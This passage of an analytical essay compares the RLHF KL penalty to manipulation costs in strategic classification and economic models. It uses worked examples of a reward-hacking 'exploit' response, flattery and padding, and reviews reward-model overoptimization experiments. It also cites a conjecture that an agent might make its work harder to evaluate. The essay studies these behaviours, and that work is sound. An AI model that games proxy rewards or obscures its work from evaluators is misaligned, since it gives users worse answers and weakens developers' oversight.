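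The same is true of words the reference does use. If it gives "kitten" and "table" each a probability of 1 in 1,000, a policy that always outputs "kitten" and one that always outputs "table" both have a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from it. A real reference policy would usually give "kitten" a higher probability than "table" when shown a cat, so base rates carry some information about meaning. But they reflect only what the reference model has learned about meaning, and they also depend on everything else that makes a response rare, such as its length or an unusual opening.

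A second difference concerns responses that the reference policy never gives. Suppose there were a fifth such response, E, with a proxy reward of 3. If becoming E cost 1, every A, B and C would do so, just as households can stop at 101 books even if no home in the original population had exactly 101. Under a KL penalty, E would never appear.

Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) rejected KL divergence for this reason in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*. They wanted players to guard against small departures from the expected play, including actions that nobody was expected to take. Strategies within a given KL divergence of the expected one never use such actions, but strategies within a given transport cost of it can.

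Not every divergence has this property. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a 2019 review, reports that KL divergence can only suppress scenarios, while variation distance, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, can also make new ones appear. The difference follows from the list of divergences compiled by Blanchet and colleagues, where the penalty for a weight w grows faster than w under KL divergence but only in proportion to w under variation distance. Changing the divergence can therefore make new responses possible, but it can't make "kitten" closer to "cat", because every divergence in this family compares the two policies one response at a time.

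### Thresholds and direction

An agent in strategic classification either moves or doesn't. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) keeps this rule for a wide range of cost functions. In the four-response example, lowering λ reduces the manipulation cost, and the population changes at only three values of λ.

| λ | Who moves | Share of D | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
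|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Nobody | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.198 |
| 0.73 to 2 | A to C | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.198 |
| 0.67 to 0.73 | A to D | 70% | 3.80 | −1.20 |
| Below 0.67 | Everyone to D | 100% | 5 | −2 |

Under the KL penalty, the share of D rises steeply but continuously as β falls.

The cause is the cost of a small step. Sending 1% of the As to C costs 0.0035 (0.01 × 0.35), and sending 2% costs exactly twice as much, so if the first move is worth making, all the others are too. With KL divergence, the cost rises very slowly at first and then faster. In the poem example, raising the frequency of flattery from 10% to 11% costs 0.0005 nats, while raising it to 20%, a change ten times as large, costs 0.044 nats, about 82 times as much. Some movement toward a higher reward is therefore always worthwhile, however large β is, but the rising cost eventually makes further movement not worthwhile.

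A developer who raises β only makes gaming rarer, whereas a high enough manipulation cost stops it altogether, as it does for the household with 100 books facing a requirement of 167. However, a population's smooth response is weak evidence of a KL-like cost. A population with varied starting points and costs would also respond gradually as λ falls, because its members would cross their thresholds at different values of λ.

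Both kinds of cost can depend on the direction of the move, though they need not. The Wasserstein distance, the transport cost that Kuhn and colleagues use, is the same from P to Q as from Q to P, but KL divergence is asymmetric. Moving from a reference policy with 10% flattery to a policy with 50% gives a KL divergence of 0.51 nats, while the reverse move, with the 50% policy as the reference, gives 0.37.

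Manipulation costs are often asymmetric too. In the linear costs of Hardt and colleagues, an agent incurs a cost for increasing an attribute but none for decreasing it, as when a family gives its books away. KL divergence is similarly asymmetric, since eliminating a rare behavior adds much less divergence than making it universal. If a behavior has a base rate of 1 in 10, never showing it adds 0.11 nats, while always showing it adds 2.30.

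A policy can also give up variety with only a small KL divergence from the reference policy. If it drops half of the reference policy's responses by probability and keeps the proportions among the rest, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) points out more generally that a policy can satisfy the RLHF objective by concentrating on a few high-reward responses while staying close to the reference in KL divergence. A proof in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) limits the divergence to log 2 and uses a reference policy that gives each of two answers almost half the time. Within that limit, a policy can give either answer nearly always. RLHF favors the answer with the higher learned reward, although in the example people would on average be much better off with the other one, which requires exactly the same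 divergence.

### One budget for many prompts

So far each response has been an agent. Another way to match the two settings is to treat each prompt as an agent whose "features" are its whole distribution of responses, which game theorists would call a mixed strategy. The agent incurs a KL divergence penalty for changing this distribution, much as agents do in some economic models.

This reading fits the training objective better. The objective averages reward and KL divergence over prompts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that its best value is the average over prompts of β · log E_ref[exp(r/β)], where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses to that prompt. (The theorem also allows for a safety constraint, which drops out when its multiplier is zero.) The objective splits into one decision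 per agent if each prompt is treated as an agent, which is an interpretation of the formula and not part of the theorem. Like a manipulation cost, the KL divergence at each prompt is never negative and is zero when the distribution is left unchanged.

The average divergence doesn't show how the divergence is spread across prompts. An average of 0.1 nats could mean 0.1 nats on every prompt, or 10 nats on 1 prompt in 100 and none on the rest. Cohen and colleagues calculated that 10 nats are enough to make an exploit with a base rate of 1 in 22,000 habitual. With 0.1 nats, the policy can use that exploit only about 2% of the time.

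A developer could get the second result without intending to. Suppose β is 0.1 and this exploit scores 1.5 above every other response on 1 prompt in 100, while on each of the other prompts, all responses score the same. The optimal policy then uses the exploit in 99% of its answers to the affected prompts. The KL divergence on those prompts is 9.9 nats, but the developer sees an average of 0.099 nats across all prompts.

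*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) starts from a stricter version of the problem, in which the limit on KL divergence applies to each prompt separately, so a large divergence on one prompt cannot be offset by small divergences on others. By contrast, *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that an influential earlier formulation implicitly includes the average over prompts in its definition of the divergence.

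With a fixed β, prompts do not compete for divergence. The only limit at each prompt is that the penalty cannot exceed the gain, so the divergence is at most the rise in that prompt's expected reward divided by β. With a budget for the average divergence, or with a β that the developer keeps adjusting to hit a target, a prompt that needs little divergence leaves more for the others.

Transport costs can also be pooled. In *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021) write the budgeted transport problem for a finite set of points with a single constraint on the average cost. An average of 0.02 per household would let 1 household in 100 spend 2 if the rest spent nothing. Strategic classification avoids this because every household has its own money and its own reason to spend it. No applicant pays as much as 2, since acceptance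 is worth no more than that, and a family that needs no books cannot pass its savings to the family next door. Pooling therefore depends on whether households share a budget, not on whether the budget limits KL divergence or transport cost.

### Where the two costs meet

As with any behavior, always giving the same response y has a KL divergence of −log π_ref(y) from the reference policy, which depends only on the response the policy ends up giving. In the four-response example, the divergence is 0.36 nats for A, 1.61 for B, 2.31 for C and 6.91 for D.

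The separable costs of Hardt and colleagues come close to this. They have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

where c₂ depends only on the destination and c₁ only on the starting point. The price of books is an example in which both functions are the same: each is 0.03 times the number of books, and a household pays the difference if it is positive. Hardt and colleagues also require every value of c₁ to be a value of c₂, which guarantees each agent at least one free option.

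Setting c₂(y) to −log π_ref(y) and c₁ to zero reproduces the cost of a constant policy, but it violates that requirement, because an A that stayed an A would incur a cost of 0.36. Using −log π_ref for both functions fixes this. The cost of moving to a rarer response is then the log of the ratio of the two base rates, and the cost of moving to a more common one is zero. Moving to D costs 6.55 from A, 5.30 from B and 4.60 from C.

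With these costs and λ = 1, nobody in the example moves, whereas the KL penalty at β = 1 shifted 28% of all probability away from A. Yet the two results come from the same numbers. Rearranging the odds formula for the optimal policy gives, for any two responses,

β · log[π*(y) / π*(x)] = r(y) − r(x) − β · log[π_ref(x) / π_ref(y)].

If y is the rarer response, the right side is the net gain to an agent that moves from x to y at the separable cost, with λ equal to β. For a move from A to D at β = 1, the net gain is 5 − 6.55 = −1.55, so a strategic agent stays at A. The KL-optimal policy gives D e^(−1.55), or about 0.21, times as often as A, which matches their shares of 0.089 and 0.421. At a β of about 0.76, the net gain is zero, so the agent is indifferent and the policy gives both responses equally often.

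This correspondence is an inference from the odds formula and the definition of separable costs, not a theorem of Hardt and colleagues. Under it, the KL-optimal policy is a softened version of a population of strategic agents whose manipulation cost is rarity. Game theorists soften choices in a similar way to model imperfect players. In a quantal response equilibrium, as Lanzetti and colleagues describe it, a player takes every action with some probability. Actions with higher payoffs are more likely, and a temperature sets how much payoff matters. In the KL-optimal policy, β is both the temperature and the weight on rarity, so a developer can't change one without changing the other.

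The separable cost matches the log in the odds formula only for moves toward rarer responses. For moves toward more common ones, the separable cost is zero, while the log is negative and acts as a subsidy. This subsidy is how the KL penalty draws probability back to the reference policy's usual answers when the rewards are equal.

Rarity would also make a poor manipulation cost from Jury's point of view. Hardt and colleagues prove that with separable costs Jury loses nothing by accepting exactly those x for which c₂(x) is above some threshold. With books, Jury accepts homes that have enough of them, which works because expensive collections and good students are correlated. If c₂ is rarity, Jury would accept only responses that the reference policy seldom gives. It could not accept the common ones instead, because any rarer response could be changed into a common one at zero cost. The cost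 would protect Jury only where good answers were rarer than bad ones. In the example, B is rarer than A, but the exploit is rarer than both.

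## Who sets the cost and who pays it

Penalizing rarity may protect Jury badly, but the idea has a precedent in economics. Economists have long studied agents who bear a cost for moving a probability distribution away from some default, and they often make that cost proportional to the KL divergence. These agents face the same mathematical problem as a policy in training, and they give up something real, such as hours of work. Their example is the best reason to call the KL penalty a manipulation cost. The main objection is that in training the developer makes up the cost and nobody gives up anything real.

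### Paying for precision

Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, describe a decision maker who must make an effort to avoid mistakes when carrying out a choice. The disutility of this effort, which economists call a control cost, counts against the payoff. They use axioms to single out one form of control cost and show that it leads to logit choice, in which every option has some chance of being selected and the odds grow exponentially with the payoff.

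Costain and Nakov (2018), in *Logit price dynamics*, apply the idea to shops. A firm in their model has all the information it needs to find the best price, but working it out takes managers' time. If managers spend no time on it, the price is a random draw from a default distribution. Concentrating probability on better prices takes hours of work proportional to the KL divergence from that default, which the firm pays for at the going wage. The firm's best distribution has the same formula as π*, with the default in place of π_ref and the wage cost of one nat of divergence in place of β.

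In the calibrated model, firms spend about 0.9% of revenue on decisions and lose another 0.5% because their prices are still imperfect. These figures come from fitting the model to data on price changes, not from records of managers' time. They show that a KL-shaped cost of plausible size can account for how firms set prices, but not that managers' hours actually grow this way.

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, by Matějka and McKay, derives a similar formula from a different cost. Its decision maker does not know what the options are worth and incurs a cost for information in proportion to the uncertainty it removes. The choices again follow a logit rule, now weighted by how good each option looked beforehand. These weights act as a default, and they change with the unit cost of information, so the default is part of the agent's own solution, whereas the reference policy stays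 fixed when a developer changes β.

Ortega and Braun (2012) derive a logarithmic cost in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, increases as that probability falls, and adds up over successive steps. Narrowing to 1 in 10 and then to 1 in 100 of those must therefore cost the same as narrowing to 1 in 1,000 at once. Only a constant times −log p satisfies these conditions, and the resulting objective is expected utility minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the agent's prior behavior.

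The cost also has a physical interpretation. If a piston confines a freely moving gas molecule to a fraction p of its box at constant temperature, the work required is proportional to −log p. Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions fixes the same amount of information, but it takes more work for a door than for a coin, and more still for a train. The axioms determine the form of the cost up to a constant factor, which depends on the object being moved. In training, that factor is β.

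### Paying to change results

A second group of models concerns moral hazard, the problem of paying someone for results when their effort can't be observed. *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt* (Hébert, 2018) is about which security an entrepreneur should sell to an investor. According to *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability* (Krähmer, 2025), Hébert lets the entrepreneur choose any probability distribution over a finite list of returns, with a divergence as the effort cost. The entrepreneur's share of each return corresponds to the reward.

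Hébert finds that debt minimizes the combined losses from lax effort and excessive risk-taking. With debt, the entrepreneur keeps everything above a fixed repayment and so gets most of the benefit of doing better. This result depends partly on the shape of the cost. Krähmer replaces the divergence with costs that need only increase as returns improve, and finds cases where debt and equity are equally good.

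*Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) uses a general cost of this kind and lets the agent choose any distribution of output. Its main result is that the agent will choose a target distribution only if the utility of the wage for each level of output equals the marginal cost of making that output slightly more likely, plus a constant that is the same for every output.

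The condition also applies to a policy. When the cost is β · KL, the marginal cost of a response is β times its log ratio, up to a constant. In the poem example, where flattery has a base rate of 0.1, a developer who wanted flattery half the time would have to reward it more than bluntness by β · (1.61 + 0.59), or 2.20β, which is the same gap the odds formula gives when solved for the reward.

However, Georgiadis and colleagues also assume that better output always costs more, and they note that divergence costs violate this assumption. Under a divergence, the default has the lowest cost, so a worker would incur a cost by producing less than the default. In their model, the agent can be idle at no cost, just as a family in the admissions game can give away its books at no cost. The KL penalty applies when a policy gets worse as well as when it gets better, which is odd for a measure of effort.

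### A strategic population that pays in nats

The closest precedent comes from research on strategic behavior itself. Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows*, model a population with distribution ρ facing a classifier that its developers keep retraining. In the competitive version, the population tries to maximize

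(the classifier's expected loss on the population) − α · KL(ρ ‖ ρ̃),

where ρ̃ is a reference distribution and α weights the cost of moving away from it. They describe this cost as the effort of manipulating features, and their example is a loan applicant who opens or closes credit cards. (The model can also include the influence of members on one another.) If the classifier stays fixed and members do not influence one another, the population's objective is exactly that of a policy in training, with the classifier's loss as proxy reward and α as β.

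They prove that the population converges to a single steady state if α is large enough relative to the curvature of the classifier's loss. People move gradually through feature space by steepest descent in a Wasserstein distance, and the KL term acts as diffusion that spreads them out. This model therefore combines the two costs of the previous section, using the Wasserstein distance for the route and the KL divergence for the destination.

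In one simulation, a population with a single peak split in two as some members crossed the classifier's threshold and others stayed behind. In another, the classifier set its threshold at 2.2 and kept it there, although 1.5 was best for the initial population. The stricter threshold gave a higher loss at first, but a lower one in the end than retraining by gradient descent. Hardt and colleagues' Jury likewise gains by requiring 167 books instead of 101. A population whose manipulation cost is KL divergence can therefore reproduce the best-known lesson of strategic classification, at least in a simulation.

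The model is less useful as evidence that KL divergence measures the actual cost of manipulation. The KL penalty for reaching a set of features rises with the number of people who reach it, but the cost of acquiring credit cards or books does not rise in this way. The KL term also serves a mathematical purpose. In these simulations the classifier's loss is not strictly convex, and the penalties supply the convexity that the convergence proof needs. Costain and Nakov likewise call entropy an especially convenient measure of precision. When modelers choose a cost function partly because they can solve the resulting model, its popularity is weak evidence about the costs agents actually face.

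### A tax without revenue

In all these models, the cost is a fact about the agent. The investor and the employer can change what they pay for results, but not how hard the results are to produce, just as Jury cannot change the price of books. The developer, however, has Jury's role and sets both the reward model and the KL penalty.

A small rearrangement makes this visible. For each response, the training objective can be written as

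[r(y) + β · log π_ref(y)] − β · log π(y).

The part in brackets depends only on the response, so it is another score. Its values for the four responses at β = 1 are as follows.

| Response | Proxy reward | log π_ref | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| B, better | 1 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| C, padded | 1 | −2.31 | −1.31 |
| D, exploit | 5 | −6.91 | −1.91 |

The exploit drops from first place to last. A developer who adds the penalty has in effect published a stricter scoring rule, which lowers the scores of responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The remaining term, −β · log π(y), averages to β times the policy's entropy, so it rewards variety. Jaques and colleagues split the penalty into the same two parts for their chatbots.

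The manipulation cost can't be folded into the score in the same way for books, because it depends on where a household starts. Reaching 101 books costs 1.83 for a household that starts with 40 and nothing for one that starts with 120, so a score based only on the final count can't include that cost. In the rearranged training objective, the reference policy is one of the scoring criteria, and nothing in the formula has a starting point.

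Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) make a general version of this objection in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, where they argue that an agent that maximizes utility minus a cost can also be described as maximizing a different utility at no cost. They add that for any policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. So the fact that a trained policy maximizes reward minus KL divergence does not show that it incurred a cost.

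An observer who sees only the reference policy and the trained policy cannot tell how much of the KL penalty is real. Ortega and Braun prove that the same final distribution can be optimal under two different penalty coefficients if the utilities change to compensate. Suppose the four responses had rewards of 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 2.75, and β were 0.5. The optimal policy would be the same as with the original rewards at β = 1, because half of the original penalty would have moved into the rewards.

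The penalty resembles a tax with rebates more than a price, although no one collects it. At β = 1, before computing a gradient, the training program subtracts 4.49 from the optimal policy's reward each time the policy gives the exploit and adds 0.51 each time it gives the ordinary answer.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) uses the term social burden for the expected cost to deserving applicants of being accepted. Suppose three households of good students have 101, 120 and 170 books. If Jury requires 101 books, all three are accepted at no cost. Raising the requirement to 167 makes Jury more accurate by keeping out the households that would buy their way in, but the first deserving household now pays 1.98, the second 1.41 and the third nothing, an average of 1.13.

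Raising β takes nothing from anyone in this way, but it can still do harm by blocking changes that users would have liked. In the four-response example, a very large β prevents the rise in gold reward that a β of about 1.7 allows. This is equivalent to the deadweight loss of a tax, which is the value of the exchanges that the tax prevents.

The KL penalty applies only during training. A policy that learned to give the exploit 89 times in 1,000 keeps doing so after deployment, with no further penalty. Among people, the expense recurs, since each new applicant has to buy books and each new household has to pay for its own move.

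### What a policy could really spend

If the KL penalty is not a real cost, something else might be. One candidate is search. Ortega and colleagues show how an agent could reach π* by trial and error, without ever computing it. The agent draws a response from π_ref and accepts it with probability exp([r(y) − r_max]/β), where r_max is the highest reward available. If it rejects the response, it draws again. The responses it accepts follow π* exactly, and the average number of draws for each is exp(r_max/β)/Z. For the four responses, this gives:

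| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average draws per accepted response | Log of that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 10 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 89 | 4.49 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 883 | 6.78 |

The last column is the log ratio of the exploit, the largest of the four log ratios. KL divergence is the average of the log ratios, so it can never be larger than the log of the number of draws from the reference policy, and can be much smaller. The two are equal when a policy always shows one behavior and keeps the reference policy's proportions among the outputs that show it. For example, a behavior with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 1,000 draws on average.

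Measuring search effort in nats understates the work of finding rare behaviors. If each draw takes the same amount of computing, finding a behavior with a base rate of 1 in a million takes 1,000 times as much computing as finding one with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, but the KL divergence only doubles. Ortega and Braun illustrate a per-draw cost with an urn of balls numbered 1 to 10, from which a player keeps the highest number drawn. At a cost of 0.02 per draw, the player does best to stop after about 35 draws. A penalty proportional to the number of draws would be far larger for rare exploits than the KL penalty is.

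Unlike blind search, training makes an exploit more common once a few samples of it have earned a high reward. Finding those first samples still depends on luck, since a response with a base rate of 1 in a million will usually not appear in the first thousand samples. The developer pays for the training steps and samples, and pays only once. Experiments that vary β are needed to show whether KL divergence at least keeps pace with the number of steps and samples.

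Another candidate for the cost is limited effort at the time of answering. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent with no reference policy or KL penalty. The agent has a budget of effort, which the paper justifies by the finite computation available for any answer, and divides it among several dimensions of quality. Each dimension improves with effort at a diminishing rate, and the evaluation system covers only some of them. The agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what the developer values, which it has absorbed to some degree.

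They prove that such an agent never puts more effort into the uncovered dimensions than the developer would want, and that total quality falls short of the best achievable. Suppose an answer has two equally valuable dimensions, presentation and accuracy, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort put into it. With a budget of 100 units of effort, the best split is 50 and 50, for a total quality of 14.1. If the evaluation covers only presentation, and the agent weighs the evaluation and the developer's values equally, accuracy counts half as much as presentation to the agent. It therefore puts 80 into presentation and 20 into accuracy, and total quality is 13.4. Doubling the budget raises the quality of both but leaves the split at 80 to 20.

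This effort is a manipulation cost in a fuller sense than the KL penalty is, because effort spent on presentation is no longer available for checking facts. The effort required can also differ by type of quality, and Wang and Huang remark that formatting takes little effort and factual accuracy takes a lot. Miller and colleagues found that such differences determine whether agents game or improve, but the KL penalty does not account for them.

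Tools make the problem worse in their model, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 20 tools create at least 210. If a developer doubled the number of checks from 20 to 40 as the tools doubled, coverage would still fall from at most 36% to at most 19%. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that an agent with a large enough budget would start using part of it to make its work harder to evaluate.

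The budget is the weak point. Wang and Huang assume only that an agent behaves as if it were dividing up effort in this way, and they leave testing this to future work. The assumption is plausible for an agent that has a limited number of steps to write and check a program. It is less plausible for flattery, since writing "this is wonderful" takes no more computation than writing "this is dull".

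### What depends on who pays

This distinction doesn't affect predictions of where a policy ends up. A household that gets its books free but owes a tax of 0.03 on each will acquire as many as one that pays a bookshop 0.03 for each. The results about π* hold on either reading, and so does everything economists have proved about agents with the same objective.

The precedents support the formula, but not the idea that a policy bears a cost. Costain and Nakov can try to estimate the cost per nat from the behavior of shops because it is a property of shops. For a policy, the corresponding number is a setting in a training program. The developer chooses that setting and the reference model, but the base rate of each response is largely outside the developer's control because it comes from the model's earlier training on enormous amounts of text. The penalty again resembles a tax, since the developer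 chooses the charge per nat but mostly takes the quantity being charged as given.

The KL penalty applies only while a program computes it correctly, whereas books cost money whether or not the admissions office considers their price. Tang and Munos showed that one common way of coding the penalty does not discourage the policy from moving away from the reference. Anyone who later fine-tunes the model on another reward can also leave the penalty out.

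A developer can penalize anything a program can measure, and chooses to penalize outputs that are rare under the reference policy. Jury, the player who designs the classifier in strategic classification, lacks this control. An admissions office, for example, cannot make unread books more expensive than read ones.

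## Proxy and gold reward as KL distance grows

Penalizing rare outputs helps a developer if outputs tend to get worse as the policy moves away from the reference. Gao and colleagues tested this by optimizing policies against proxy reward models and measuring both proxy and gold reward during optimization. As KL distance grew, proxy reward kept rising, while gold reward rose and then fell.

Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, distinguishes this pattern from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning proxy reward, but proxy reward is the wrong measure. Lambert also describes an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one model, and after about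 150,000 training samples its gains stopped carrying over to the other. Both models were proxies, so the experiment had no measure of true quality.

### The experiment

Gao and colleagues labeled each of their 100,000 comparisons by marking the response with the higher score from the 6-billion-parameter gold model as better, so the labels contained no noise. They kept a tenth of the comparisons for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the team left out two smaller ones that did little better than chance.

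The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters that had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. The team optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to each prompt from the unchanged reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The kept responses form a new distribution whose KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.

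Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the main curves show how a policy scores at each KL distance when moving away from the reference policy is not penalized. In the runs with a penalty, its effect on gold reward was similar to that of stopping training early.

The horizontal axis of the curves is the KL distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly as the square of the change, so d grows roughly in proportion to the change. In the poem example, a change ten times as large made the KL divergence about 82 times as large but d only about nine times as large.

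The team shifted all scores so that the reference policy's average was zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above that average. They also rescaled each proxy to fit the gold model's preferences as well as possible, which makes proxy and gold reward comparable.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model scored this definition above "A sponge", so it makes mistakes too. Rewards for a single prompt fluctuate like this, and the curves are smooth only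 when averaged over many prompts.

### Two curves and their peaks

For best-of-n, average gold reward closely followed

d(a − b · d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

d(a − b · log d).

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (This b is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β.) In the best-of-n formula, a is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and b is the rate at which that gain shrinks.

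Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b · d, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b · log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b · exp(a/b − 1).

The coefficients in the next table are invented to show how the formulas work.

| | Best-of-n, a = 0.6, b = 0.12 | Reinforcement learning, a = 0.5, b = 0.2 |
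|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 20 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Distance d at which gold reward is back to 0 | 5 | 12.2 |
| KL divergence there (nats) | 25 | 148 |

With these numbers, a developer using best-of-n would reach the peak with about 1,400 responses per prompt, but would need about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can get to the far side of its curve simply by continuing. Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. (The real experiments also showed reinforcement learning using far more KL divergence than best-of-n.)

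The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted later results. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This was a real but modest test, since d increased only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked them against the rest. This is weaker evidence because they had chosen the formula after seeing the data.

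The reinforcement learning formula is also a poor guide to very light optimization. As d approaches zero, −log d and the slope both grow without limit, which would make the first tiny step away from the reference policy infinitely rewarding per unit of distance. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the team found that it extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power of d, which needs a third coefficient, but the best fits had such small exponents that the curve was nearly logarithmic.

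### The gap between proxy and gold reward

Proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to d, but the team could not find a satisfactory formula for it. Their extrapolations were consistently too low at large distances.

The proxy–gold gap is proxy reward minus gold reward at the same KL distance. Gao and colleagues describe it as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward, and take it as a sign of how far the policy exploits the proxy. The following table reuses the invented best-of-n coefficients and adds an invented proxy reward of 0.7d. The last column divides the slope of gold reward by that of proxy reward, which gives the change in gold reward per additional point of proxy reward.

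| d | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap | Gold reward per further point of proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 0.72 | 1.38 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 0.48 | 2.32 | −0.51 |

The time to stop is when the gap starts to grow faster than proxy reward. A growing gap alone is not a reason to stop, because the gap also grows while gold reward is still rising. A developer without a gold reward model sees only the second column, which shows nothing unusual at 2.5.

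The gap between proxy and gold reward grows partly because of noise in the proxy. Suppose that proxy reward is gold reward plus independent noise. Picking responses with high proxy reward then also favors responses whose noise happens to be high. If gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed and the noise has half the variance of gold reward, each further point of proxy reward brings, on average, two-thirds of a point of gold reward. Because this rate is constant, noise of this kind makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward but can't make it fall.

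Gao and colleagues attribute b, the coefficient behind the fall in gold reward, mainly to the reward model's errors on responses unlike any in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length at which they stop improving. The team attributes the difference between a and the slope of proxy reward to noise. That difference is 0.1 per unit of distance in the table, so noise would account for 0.1 of the 0.22 gap at d = 1, but only 0.4 of the 2.32 gap at d = 4. This reading of the coefficients is plausible, but the team did not test it separately.

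### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL distance when the proxy reward model was larger. Both coefficients for best-of-n changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, the team could keep a the same for every size and let only b fall as the proxy grew. Small changes in b have a large effect on the peak because b is inside an exponential. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.16 moves the peak from 20 nats to 70 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.34.

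More comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients did not follow as regular a trend. (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* later proposed a law for the number of comparisons.) With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and repeated passes through the same data did not help. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Larger proxies did not get past the threshold with much less data, but the team warns that this result contradicted some of its other findings and may be peculiar to the setup.

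Policy size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy's errors sooner, as one might have expected it to, although two sizes are too few to establish a rule.

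### The return to manipulation

The natural counterpart of the gap between proxy and gold reward in strategic classification is the return to manipulation, the part of a score increase that reflects no increase in quality. In the game of Hardt and colleagues, this is the whole increase. In reward-model optimization, the policy can also improve in quality, so the gap includes only the part of the proxy increase that gold reward doesn't match.

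The gap between proxy and gold reward corresponds imperfectly to manipulation, for two reasons. First, noise can widen the gap without any manipulation. For example, a school that admits the top scorers on an unreliable test will find them a little disappointing even if nobody cheated. Second, the gap includes any fall in gold reward. In the four-response example, the optimal policy at β = 1 raised proxy reward by 0.63 and lowered gold reward by 0.05, so the gap grew by 0.68. An agent whose score rises by 0.63 can gain at most that much from manipulation. The remaining 0.05 is a loss to the people who wanted good answers.

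A counterpart of the whole curve is harder to find in strategic classification, because researchers there usually take the cost of moving as given and study how agents respond to it. One could trace such a curve by fixing the classifier, lowering the cost in steps, and plotting the population's average score and average quality against its spending, which is the average cost before multiplying by the weight λ. The table below gives these values for the earlier population of 1,000 responses, first with the original costs, where padding an answer cost less than improving it, and then with those two costs swapped.

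| Average spending | Proxy reward | Gold reward if padding is cheap | Gold reward if improving is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 4.20 | 3.80 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| 5.99 | 5.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

Spending and proxy reward are the same in both cases, but gold reward rises and then falls only if improving is cheap. By this analogy, the hump in the measured curves means that optimization's first changes to the policies were, on balance, improvements.

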